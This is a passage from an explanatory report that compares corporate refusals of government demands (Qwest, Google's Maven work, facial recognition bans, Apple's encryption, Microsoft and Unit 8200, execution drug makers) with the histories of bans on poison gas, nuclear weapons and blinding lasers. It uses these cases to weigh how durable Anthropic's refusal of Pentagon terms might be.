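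The NSA had told Qwest that no court order was necessary. EFF recounts that Qwest's lawyers asked the agency to take its proposal to the FISA court, the secret court that approves intelligence surveillance, and that the agency declined. In a statement quoted by CBS News, the lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, then Qwest's chief executive, said Nacchio had concluded that the requests broke the Telecommunications Act's privacy rules. Qwest's objection was narrower than Anthropic's, because a court order would probably have satisfied Qwest, while Anthropic objects to surveillance that it thinks is largely legal.

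No other large carrier is known to have followed Qwest in refusing. The NSA could partly do without Qwest's records, because a call between two companies' customers leaves a record with both companies. Qwest was the main local phone company in Arizona, so if the Phoenix secretary had had a landline in 2002, the NSA might have missed her calls to neighbours but not her calls to a relative whose carrier cooperated.

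Nacchio's claim that Qwest lost contracts because it refused is hard to assess. In 2006 his lawyer said the request came in autumn 2001. But in court papers unsealed in October 2007, Nacchio said he had refused at a meeting on 27 February 2001, months before the September 11 attacks, and that the NSA and other agencies had then denied Qwest contracts, according to ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* (2007). By then a jury had convicted him on 19 counts of insider trading, and he was appealing against a six-year sentence, as LawFuel reports. The claim helped his defence, because an executive who expected large secret contracts had a reason to be confident about Qwest's earnings when he sold his shares. The two dates may refer to separate requests. No court ruled on whether the NSA had retaliated. Anthropic had better evidence, because Pentagon officials announced its punishment and put their reasons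 in a memo.

Customers sued AT&T and other carriers in about forty cases. In July 2008 Congress told the courts to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified that the carrier had received written government assurance that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. A federal judge dismissed the cases the following year. Supporters of the immunity argued that companies asked for help in an emergency should be able to rely on the government's word, and would otherwise hesitate next time. Opponents answered that the privacy laws were meant to make companies hesitate. In Granovetter's terms, the immunity reduced the risk of complying for the next carrier but did nothing for the one that had refused.

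Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, two years after Snowden exposed it. By then Qwest was no longer an independent company, because CenturyLink had bought it in 2011.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to bring machine learning into military intelligence, starting with software that picks out objects in drone video. Google's contract was small, at around $9 million. In the spring of 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract.

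Google also published AI principles ruling out surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms" and AI whose main purpose is to injure people. It said it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. The surveillance pledge was weaker than it looked because nobody had defined those norms. A government that buys location records can say that no accepted norm forbids this.

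After Google left Maven on principle, Palantir took over its part of the project. Anduril, a weapons start-up, joined in 2018, and Amazon and Microsoft also contributed. In October 2018 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said the country would be in trouble if large technology companies turned their backs on the Pentagon. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending limit on Palantir's Maven Smart System from $480 million to $1.3 billion. During the war with Iran in 2026, the system ran on Anthropic's Claude.

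Google's pledge restrained it for a time. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its principles. But by December 2022 it had won a share of the successor contract, and on 4 February 2025 it deleted the list of uses it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the change in a blog post, arguing that AI had grown from a specialist subject into a general technology, that countries were competing to lead it, and that democracies should win.

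Hassabis and Manyika's argument will persuade people who think elected governments should have the best tools. But they did not have to persuade anyone outside Google, because the pledge had only ever bound Google. The company dropped it after six years and eight months, and fourteen months later accepted the Pentagon's "any lawful government purpose" terms.

### Police facial recognition

Three large companies restricted facial recognition in June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon announced on 10 June that police could not use its Rekognition service for a year, to give Congress time to pass rules. The next day, Microsoft said it had not sold the technology to American police departments and would not do so until there was a national law grounded in human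 rights.

The companies that sold most of the facial recognition used by police did not join this apparent norm cascade. In the case that had drawn the most attention to the technology, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. The software came from DataWorks Plus and used algorithms from NEC and Rank One Computing. All three companies kept selling, as did Clearview AI, which compares a face with billions of photos collected from the web and has since sold its service to Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

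The three promises had exceptions from the start, and the companies later interpreted the promises narrowly. Amazon exempted groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims. It extended its ban indefinitely in 2021. In early 2024, however, a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition to search seized images for things such as weapons and nudity. Amazon said this did not break the ban, which concerned matching faces. In 2023 IBM won a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics system that includes face matching. IBM argued that comparing a photo with a database is not "general-purpose" facial recognition or mass surveillance. Both interpretations of the wording are defensible, but few people in 2020 would have guessed that the promises allowed this work.

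Microsoft has kept closest to its promise. In 2024 it also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. Congress had not passed a national law by the end of 2025, so Microsoft's condition for selling remained unmet.

### Apple, the FBI and the British Home Office

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but could not open it. Since 2014 Apple had encrypted iPhones by default with a key that depended on the owner's passcode, and it kept no copy of the key. Ten wrong guesses could erase the phone's data. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write a version of its software without that limit so the FBI could try every passcode.

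In 2016, the FBI sought to make Apple write software to help it unlock a suspect's iPhone. The FBI had a strong case because it had a warrant, the suspect was dead, and the county that owned the phone had consented. Apple answered that the software would work on other iPhones too, and that other police forces and governments would then demand it. Google, Microsoft and Facebook backed Apple in court. The day before the March hearing, the Justice Department asked for a delay, and a week later it said it had got into the phone with an outside party's help. The courts therefore never settled whether a company must write software to defeat its own security.

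Apple was harder to replace than Qwest or Google had been. An iPhone accepts only system software that Apple has signed, so no competitor could have supplied what the FBI asked for. The alternative was to find a flaw in the phone, and an industry grew up to do this, with firms such as Cellebrite and Grayshift selling unlocking tools to police forces. Apple closes the flaws as it finds them. These tools weaken Apple's position, but police generally have to hold a phone to use them, so they cannot be used to search everyone's phones at once.

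Rivals also followed Apple in expanding encryption, or were already doing so. WhatsApp finished encrypting all its users' messages in April 2016, and Google had begun to require encryption on most new Android phones. Encrypting lost them no contracts, and many customers liked the result.

The dispute in Britain concerns data stored on Apple's servers. In December 2022 Apple launched Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to most iCloud data on the user's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even when it receives a lawful request. In January 2025 the British government served Apple with a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The law forbids companies to reveal that they have received such a notice (JURIST, *UK withdraws Apple data access mandate amidst pressure from US*, 2025). In February 2025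 Apple withdrew the feature for British users (Martin, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, 2026).

Apple had not built a back door, but without the feature it holds the keys to most British users' iCloud data and can hand that data over. The government had therefore got much of what it wanted in Britain, but its order would have covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world, according to an August 2025 court filing reported in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*. Apple's best protection at that point came from the US government, whose director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that month that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data.

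Britain then issued a narrower order covering only users in the UK, and Apple went back to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, to challenge it (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice, and rejected the government's argument that confirming this would damage national security. The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. It will probably do so in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Users outside Britain can still turn the feature on.

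### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to Amnesty International, the system held millions of civilian calls that analysts could replay. Nine days later Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review and said that its standard terms of service already prohibited this kind of use.

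On 25 September Microsoft disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Its president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country. Because Microsoft had promised its customers privacy, he wrote, it investigated without opening the unit's files, using only its own business records, such as accounts and emails. These showed that the Israeli defence ministry was using AI services and a data centre in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain.

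The ban on mass surveillance had been in the contract all along, but it had no effect until someone outside Microsoft described what was happening. Once Microsoft knew, it could act quickly because the service ran on its own servers. This supports OpenAI's argument for supplying the Pentagon only through the cloud, but journalists are far less likely to find out about OpenAI's classified work.

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's story, weeks before Microsoft cut the unit off. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to move them to Amazon Web Services, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions, so the destination remains unconfirmed.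 If the sources were right, the unit had ample time to change supplier in the 50 days between the story and the shutdown.

Microsoft kept its other business with the Israeli defence ministry, including security work, and has not announced any reversal of the cut-off. In May 2026 the company appeared on the Pentagon's list of firms that had agreed to "lawful operational use" of their technology on classified networks. Smith's principle ought to apply there too, but nobody outside knows whether Microsoft's contract includes it.

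### The drugs that American prisons could not buy

In January 2011 Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped producing it. Thirty-four of the 35 states that executed prisoners by lethal injection used the drug. According to Correctional News' *Hospira Scraps Lethal Injection Drug* (2011), Hospira had planned to make it in Italy, but the Italian authorities would not allow exports that might be used in executions, and the company said it could not stop the drug from reaching prisons.

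Britain also banned exports of sodium thiopental to the United States after learning that a London business was supplying American executioners. In December 2011 the European Union put controls on exports of execution drugs generally. Lain (2026) writes in *Lethal Injection Then and Now* that European governments had spent decades petitioning governors and filing court briefs against the death penalty, with no effect.

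In 2001 Abbott Laboratories asked American prison departments not to use its sodium thiopental in executions, but its distributors did not distinguish between executions and other uses, so states could still get the drug. Companies tightened their distribution only after the European governments had acted. In *Death Penalty Drugs and the International Moral Marketplace*, Gibson and Lain (2015) conclude that those governments, not the drug industry's own norms, caused the shortage.

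Other companies then followed. *Pfizer blocks sales of its drugs for executions* (Dyer, 2016) reports that Pfizer, which had bought Hospira, restricted the sale of seven products in May 2016, after which all 25 makers of possible execution drugs approved by the US regulator, including foreign firms, had declared their opposition. The companies were probably not acting on values alone, since one investor had sold $70 million of shares in the drug maker Mylan because it could not guarantee that its products would stay out of execution chambers.

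States with the death penalty saw drug companies' refusal to supply execution drugs as private interference with lawful punishments. The attorney general of Arkansas accused the companies of trying to "circumvent the rule of law", which is close to what the Pentagon said of Anthropic. States looked for other suppliers. Arizona bought drugs from a distributor that worked out of the back of a London driving school. NPR's *Unmarked cars and secret orders* (2024) revealed that Texas had a pharmacy near San Antonio make the drug to order. In Ohio, an official told staff to say they were from the Department of Mental Health when they phoned a supplier.

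Some companies sued. In 2018 a Nevada court found that the state had used "subterfuge" to get a sedative made by Alvogen, and barred the state from using the drug in an upcoming execution. In Arkansas, a judge sided with the distributor McKesson, but the state's supreme court lifted the judge's order and Arkansas executed four men in eight days.

Several states passed laws to hide their execution drug suppliers. Georgia did so soon after the public learned about the driving school, and Arkansas made it a felony to recklessly reveal which companies' drugs it used. The Death Penalty Information Center's *DPI's 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that Kentucky and Idaho passed laws in 2026 that shield their execution procedures from the usual administrative rules or court review. Indiana's law also conceals the supplier, and Indiana Public Media's *New records show additional Indiana dollars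 paid* (2026) reports that the state paid $100,000 for a single dose. Indiana had none of its execution drug, pentobarbital, in June 2026, but it used the drug to execute Jeffrey Weisheit on 5 November.

The refusals delayed executions. South Carolina could not get the drugs and executed nobody for 13 years. It resumed in September 2024 with a lethal injection, after passing a law that hid its suppliers. Louisiana went 15 years without an execution for the same reason and resumed in 2025 with nitrogen gas, according to Death Penalty Focus' *14 people have been executed in eight states so far this year*. Across the country, states executed 46 people in 2010, 20 in 2016 and 8 in 2021. This fall also had other causes, including fewer death sentences and the pandemic, so the two states are better evidence of the shortage's effect.

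Executions then rose again, to 25 in 2024 and 47 in 2025, the most since 2009. Robin Maher, who runs the Death Penalty Information Center, attributes the 2025 rise to pressure from the Trump administration (quoted in Axios, *America is seeing an uptick in executions*, 2026). The center's *Execution List 2026* (2026) lists 39 state executions in 2026 up to 19 November, 20 of them in Florida. All 39 were by lethal injection, and none began with sodium thiopental. Florida began with etomidate, Alabama and Oklahoma used midazolam, and the other four states used pentobarbital alone.

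Lain argues that the refusals also worked indirectly, because states bought drugs from dubious sources, hid what they were doing and botched executions in public, which made people think about a punishment they had mostly ignored. Support for the death penalty has fallen to 49 percent, the lowest since 1971, in a Gallup poll taken after Tennessee failed to kill Christa Pike in September, according to *Map of States With Most Executions* (Miller and Mesa, 2026). But many executions are botched because staff cannot find a vein, which has nothing to do with who makes the drug. If worse substitutes did help to change minds, prisoners suffered for it, much as people like the secretary would suffer from a weaker surveillance model's additional mistakes.

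### Which refusals lasted

| Refusal | Who supplied the buyer instead | Did rivals follow? | What supported the refusal | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwest, call records, after 2001 | AT&T and, reportedly, other carriers | No | Privacy law, as Qwest read it | Congress ended bulk collection in 2015; Qwest no longer exists |
| Google, Project Maven, 2018 | Palantir and others | No | Published principles | Google dropped the pledge in 2025 and now supplies classified networks |
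| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, police facial recognition, 2020 | NEC, Clearview AI and other specialists | Specialists did not | Public promises with exceptions | Amazon and Microsoft have not lifted their bans; IBM has sold face matching in Britain |
| Apple, access to encrypted data, 2016 and 2025 | Phone-hacking firms | Yes, on default encryption | Product design | iPhones remain encrypted; British users lack one iCloud feature, and a court case is pending |
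| Microsoft, Unit 8200, 2025 | Reportedly Amazon Web Services | None known | Contract terms and control of the servers | No announced reversal; other defence sales kept |
| Drug makers, executions, from 2011 | Made-to-order pharmacies and secret suppliers | Yes, all 25 approved makers | European export controls and distribution contracts | No maker is known to have given in; 39 executions by 19 November |

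The cases of Google, Apple and the drug makers fit the idea that refusals last when they are built into products or backed by law, and fade when they are only promises. Google's pledge ended when its leaders changed their minds. Apple would have to redesign the iPhone to abandon its position, and customers would notice. Abbott's 2001 letter achieved nothing, but once European law cut off the supply, companies wrote the same refusal into contracts they could enforce in court.

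Amazon's and Microsoft's facial recognition bans were only promises, yet neither company has lifted its ban after more than six years. This is probably because keeping the bans costs little. Microsoft gave up a market that it said it had never entered, while Google's principles kept it from billions of dollars of Pentagon work. The cost of a refusal may therefore matter as much as its form, and Anthropic's refusal was expensive.

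The law did not always help companies that refused, either. Qwest relied on a privacy statute, and Congress responded by protecting the companies that had ignored Qwest's reading of it. British law required Apple to keep a way into its customers' data, so Apple withdrew a protection it had built into its product from the whole country. American states used secrecy laws to get around the drug makers' contracts. The European export controls worked because the governments that passed them were not carrying out the executions. A government that wants to watch its own population is less likely to pass a law that stops it from doing so.

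Rivals followed the refuser on encryption and execution drugs, where doing so cost little or was even profitable. Encryption attracted customers, and execution drugs brought in little money and a lot of bad publicity. Where a rival could win the refuser's contract, as with Maven, it usually did. Developers choosing between Anthropic's position and the Pentagon's contracts are in a situation closer to Palantir's in 2018 than to Pfizer's in 2016.

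Cause and effect may also run the other way. Perhaps Apple built encryption into its phones because it was already committed to privacy, and would have held out anyway. If so, building limits into a product would not make a less committed company more likely to hold out, because it could remove them. Six well-known cases cannot settle this, especially since companies that refused or gave in quietly are missing from the record.

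None of the six refusals ended the practice in question, though Apple's and the drug makers' made it slower and more expensive. Buyers nearly always found another way within months, though a few states went years without execution drugs.

Anthropic could drop its contract terms and usage policy, as Google dropped its pledge. But Anthropic also trains Claude to decline some requests, and that training works even on classified networks. It may be the most durable part of Anthropic's refusal, as the equivalent was for Apple, but the D.C. Circuit majority also cited it as a reason to keep Claude out of military systems.

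## Why did some weapons taboos hold?

After each of the six refusals, the buyer still wanted the product and usually found another seller. A weapons prohibition has to restrain the buyer, since the state that gives up a weapon is normally the one that would have bought it. Three such prohibitions, on poison gas, nuclear weapons and lasers built to blind, have mostly held among states able to break them. Scholars disagree about how much of this is due to norms.

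### How gas became a forbidden weapon

Governments first banned gas shells in 1899, before any army had them. Delegates to the Hague peace conference that year outlawed shells designed only to spread asphyxiating gas. *Norms and Deterrence*, an essay by the political scientists Price and Tannenwald, argues that they agreed largely because they thought the ban would matter little. One American delegate, the naval officer Alfred Mahan, refused because he saw no sense in forbidding gas while allowing a torpedo to drown hundreds of sailors at night. The declaration bound its signatories only in wars among themselves, and it stopped applying if an outsider joined the fighting.

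Germany had accepted the declaration, but on 22 April 1915 its troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. Because the gas came from cylinders rather than shells, Germany could claim to have kept to the letter of the ban. German officials also argued, much as Mahan had, that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. Britain and France soon used gas too. By common estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war, and by 1918 the norm against it appeared to have failed.

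People who wanted gas weapons accidentally helped revive the norm against them. After the First World War, chemical manufacturers seeking tariffs and officers defending their gas warfare departments told the American and British public that future gas attacks would be catastrophic. Opponents of gas repeated these warnings. Both sides exaggerated the danger, since soldiers could protect themselves from gas better than from most other new weapons, but the warnings led to new demands for a ban.

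At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like high explosive, which armies could use against soldiers but not against cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, ignored them and proposed a complete ban on using gas first. The other delegates accepted it, partly because they thought it repeated existing law and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never came into force, but negotiators used its gas clause as the basis for the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Price and Tannenwald think governments would probably not have agreed to these bans without the 1899 declaration, which let them present each ban as a reaffirmation of existing law.

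The Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, but states could still make and store them. Many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The United States signed the protocol but took fifty years to ratify it. In the Senate debate, David Reed argued that it was kinder to blind an enemy with gas for an hour than to bayonet him or riddle him with shrapnel.

Italy broke the Protocol in 1935–36 by using gas in Ethiopia, claiming that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. Some observers then expected gas to be used routinely in the next European war.

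### Why armies held back in the Second World War

In the Second World War, Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States all had poison gas but, contrary to expectations, did not use it against one another's armies on Europe's battlefields. Germany held back even though it had nerve agents that its enemies lacked. The restraint did not extend much further. Japan used gas in China, and Germany murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers.

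This pattern fits the simplest explanation, fear of retaliation. Each side in Europe had warned the other that it would answer gas with gas, while the victims in Ethiopia and China could not respond in kind. Price and Tannenwald accept that fear played a part, but they point to wars in which armies held back even though they faced no such threat, including Korea, Algeria and Vietnam. They also cite the Pacific islands, where gas would have been very effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels. That example is weaker than they suggest because Japan did have gas, though by 1945 it could not have retaliated on anything like the American scale.

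Their better argument is that deterrence theory does not explain why fear of gas attacks in return restrained governments more than fear of firestorms. Both sides could also expect retaliation for burning cities and sinking merchant ships, and they did both anyway.

Another explanation is that gas was not much use, because wind can blow it back, masks blunt it, and an army that uses it has to move and fight in protective clothing. But military staffs never agreed on this and often rated gas highly. Price and Tannenwald say it could have been devastating on the beaches of Dunkirk and Normandy, for example.

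Price attributes the restraint to an inherited stigma. The treaties had set gas apart from other weapons, so a government could not use it without making a political decision that everyone would notice. Officers had little reason to train with a weapon that their governments might never let them use. Historians usually list the armies' poor preparation as a separate reason for the restraint, but Price thinks the poor preparation was partly a result of the stigma. If so, the norm had most of its effect in peacetime, by keeping gas out of military routine.

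Stigma alone cannot explain why some weapons taboos held, as Jeffrey Legro shows in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994). Between the wars, governments had condemned the use of gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the bombing of non-military targets as inhumane. When war came, they wanted to respect all three limits, but only the one on gas held.

Legro attributes the survival of some taboos to organisational culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. Every war produces accidents and ambiguous incidents. If a forbidden method suits the service's culture, its officers blame the enemy, publicise the incident and stress the advantages of retaliating. If it does not, they hush the incident up and accept that it was an accident. Something like the second response occurred at Bari, Italy, in December 1943, when German bombers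 hit an American ship secretly carrying mustard gas bombs. The gas poisoned hundreds of people, and Allied commanders concealed the cause.

Several of these restraints operated at once in a dispute within the British government. In July 1944, while German flying bombs were falling on London, Winston Churchill asked his military chiefs to study drenching Germany with gas, and told them to leave morality out of it. Their planners advised against it, arguing that gas would slow the Allied advance in France and provoke German gas attacks on British civilians. Churchill gave way, complaining that he could not make headway against "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

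Wartime leaders held back from using gas because of retaliation and military convenience, as Legro and the deterrence theorists would expect. But Churchill also expected moral opposition, though he did not share it. Legro's and Price's accounts can both be true. Legro better explains why the limit on gas outlasted the limits on submarine warfare and bombing civilians, while Price better explains why generals in 1944 had so little attachment to a weapon that their predecessors had used every week in 1918.

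### Gas since 1945

Iraq used gas heavily in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and in March 1988 killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with it in the town of Halabja. It did not admit using gas until the last year of the war, and even then it claimed to support the general rule against it. Price and Tannenwald regard this as a sign that the taboo had grown stronger, because Germany had defended gas as humane in 1915 and Iraq did not. The second of the five tests at the start of this report gives their view some support. But foreign governments did very little to punish Iraq, and the norm affected what its leaders said much more than what they did. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they saw the matter differently because they lived on "a civilized continent". For most of its history, the ban gave more protection to people whom the great powers regarded as their equals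 than to anyone else.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went beyond the Geneva Protocol by banning production and possession as well as use. It has 193 member states and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last stockpiles that members had declared.

Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when its government's forces fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin at suburbs of Damascus in August 2013, killing hundreds of people, perhaps 1,400. It joined within weeks, under American and Russian pressure and to avert threatened air strikes, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) recounts. It then handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Price (2013) argued in October that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, since both sides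 in the civil war denied responsibility and most governments were outraged.

He was too optimistic about Syria. The government went on using sarin and dropped barrel bombs filled with chlorine, according to repeated UN and OPCW investigations summarised in L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria and its ally Russia denied it each time. The United States bombed Syrian military sites in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France. The OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, as Oman Observer reported. Russia, China and Iran voted against. It was the first time the organisation had imposed this penalty on a member, according to Newsday (2026).

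The OPCW restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports. So Syria had kept some weapons throughout its eleven years of membership under Assad. Assad lied because of the stigma and gave up most of his stockpile because of a threat of bombing, but it took a change of government to end the programme.

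Others have broken the ban on a smaller scale. In March 2018 Russian agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal with the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury, England. *Chemical Weapons and the Hierarchy of Victims* (Horschig and Tezcür, 2021) compares Skripal's case with the treatment of less prominent victims. In May 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denied. The OPCW's director-general told members that the growing number of allegations worldwide was of "great concern" (*Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session*, 2025).

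Any country with a chemical industry could make a simple gas like chlorine, yet very few armies have used one as a weapon since 1945. Those that did must have considered it an option, so the ban is better described as a strong norm than as a strict taboo.

### The bomb that leaders learned not to use

The norm against nuclear weapons began after they were used, and for decades no treaty stated it. American planners in 1945 did not think they were crossing a line. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki continued a campaign of burning Japanese cities, and a firebombing raid on Tokyo in March had caused more destruction than either. Some of the scientists who built the bomb were among the first to object, and in June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck urged the government not to use it on Japan without warning. But soon after the war, 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombings,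 according to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*.

President Truman, who had ordered the atomic attacks on Japan, became reluctant to order a third. He put nuclear weapons under civilian control and proposed international control of atomic energy at the United Nations, which set them apart from other weapons. Price and Tannenwald suggest that history might have gone quite differently if Eisenhower had been president first.

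Eisenhower took office in 1953, when the Korean War was still going on and small nuclear weapons had just become available for battlefield use. He and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat nuclear weapons like any other weapon. The minutes of a March 1953 meeting record them agreeing that the "tabu" around atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Tannenwald's evidence indicates that public opposition worried them more than any material obstacle. They disagreed with the norm but had to take it into account, and they tried and failed to weaken it. In Bicchieri's terms, they did not share the conviction behind the norm but believed that others would blame them for breaking it, and this belief was enough to influence them.

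Five years later, during a crisis over the Chinese islands of Quemoy and Matsu, State Department officials who thought Dulles too eager for a nuclear strike estimated how many civilians it would kill. The estimates seem to have made him less eager. At the time of the 1991 Gulf War, one senior official reportedly dismissed the nuclear option, saying "We just don't do things like that." Tannenwald interprets these events as a shift in the norm, from an outside constraint on American leaders to part of how they saw their country.

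Fear of retaliation cannot fully explain this restraint. For roughly the first ten years the United States had close to a monopoly, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991. But there were other reasons for restraint, including a scarcity of bombs in the early years, objections from allies, and officers' doubts that the weapons would do much good. Colin Powell, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the Gulf War, wrote in his memoirs that he had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. They found that seriously damaging a single armoured division spread across the desert would take a considerable number of weapons. He showed the result to the defence secretary and had the study destroyed. His decision to destroy it suggests embarrassment, which is evidence for a norm, though the option was still thinkable enough for him to commission the study.

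Sceptics add that the United States never faced a case where its vital interests depended on using the bomb, so the norm has not had a hard test. Price and Tannenwald answer that American leaders once considered using nuclear weapons in crises where much less was at stake, and that later leaders would not have done so.

The norm also became easier to obey because leaders, who did not expect to use nuclear weapons, paid for precise and powerful conventional ones instead. In the Gulf War, the coalition used fuel-air explosives, which military officials compared to a small nuclear blast. Its bombing of Iraq's power and water systems also led to many civilian deaths from disease. Price and Tannenwald call these "permissive effects", meaning that a taboo on one weapon can make others that do similar harm seem acceptable.

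### Would the public enforce the nuclear taboo?

If public opinion restrained Eisenhower, it matters whether the public would object to a nuclear strike. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this by having a sample of Americans read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack it with nuclear or conventional missiles, which would kill about the same number of civilians. The nuclear missiles had a 90 percent chance of destroying the laboratory, and the conventional missiles' chance varied between groups. About 19 percent of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when the conventional missiles' chance was also 90 percent, about 39 percent when it was 70 percent, and just over half when it was 45 percent.

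The public had some aversion to nuclear weapons, since four in five chose the conventional strike when it worked equally well. But many people chose the nuclear strike when it was more likely to succeed. Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that Americans' attitudes depend mostly on military usefulness and have few of the features of a taboo.

In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a choice closer to the one in 1945. Iran had attacked an American warship, and the United States had invaded and become bogged down. The president could either continue towards Tehran, which was expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to shock the government into surrender. In one version the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians and in another 2 million.

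About 60 percent approved of the bombing in the first version. Approval was almost the same in the second, which had twenty times as many deaths, Sagan told an audience at Harvard (The Harvard Crimson, 2017). When asked which option they would choose themselves, somewhat fewer people picked the bomb, about 56 percent in the first version and 48 percent in the second. In a further version, a conventional air raid would kill the same 100,000 people, and about two-thirds preferred the raid to the ground war. Making the air attack nuclear therefore reduced support for it by only about ten percentage points. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that Americans' support for sparing civilians was "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war".

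These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the public finds nuclear use unthinkable. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, read them as a warning that voters might not restrain President Trump. Critics have mostly questioned what such surveys measure. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the scenarios are fictitious and leave out the political argument that would surround a real decision. Before the 2016 presidential election, they ran an experiment using Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons, so that respondents would judge a challenge to the norm during a partisan contest.

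Disapproval from abroad may also help enforce a taboo. NSC-68, an American policy paper of 1950, predicted that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war but that more people in Western Europe would doubt it was just (Schwartz 2024). Experiments in the United States and India, described in Lawfare, give little support to the idea that foreign disapproval would restrain nuclear use. Between 37 and 54 percent of respondents backed nuclear use, and they were no less supportive when an ally or partner dropped the bomb than when their own government did. None of the imaginary targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had no retaliation to fear.

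The norm may depend more on officials than on voters. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied records of 26 wargames that American officials and experts played between 1958 and 1972, and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents who had none. Such a norm can also rest on a mistaken belief, because presidents who think the public would condemn them are restrained whether or not they are right. This is Kuran's point about hidden preferences, applied to a belief that helps prevent nuclear use. The restraint could weaken if presidents learned from the surveys that the public might not condemn them.

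Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it repeatedly hinted that it might use them. In November that year the leaders of the G20, a group that includes Russia, China and India, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Deterrence is probably part of the reason Russia has not used them, though Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and NATO had not promised to defend it.

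### Lasers built to blind

Sweden tried to stop the use of lasers against people before armies had adopted it, but its proposals at two disarmament meetings in 1988 failed. An American legal memorandum of the time, which the International Committee of the Red Cross reprints in its casebook, cited the failure as evidence that other countries saw no need for a restriction.

Over the next few years the Red Cross gathered doctors and military experts to describe the injuries, and Human Rights Watch publicised the weapons being developed. In September 1995 the Pentagon gave up lasers designed to blind people permanently. A month later, a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol that forbids states to use or transfer such lasers. The technology was close to being used in battle by then. A Chinese company had offered arms fair visitors a laser for injuring eyes that year, and the US Army cancelled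 its own portable laser in October.

*Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (Crootof, 2015) calls the ban on these lasers by far the most successful ban on a new kind of weapon, since at that time no state had ever used one in armed conflict. The norm has since survived some disputes, even as laser devices have become cheap and common. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of temporarily blinding sailors with a military-grade laser, and China replied that its crew had used only harmless handheld devices.

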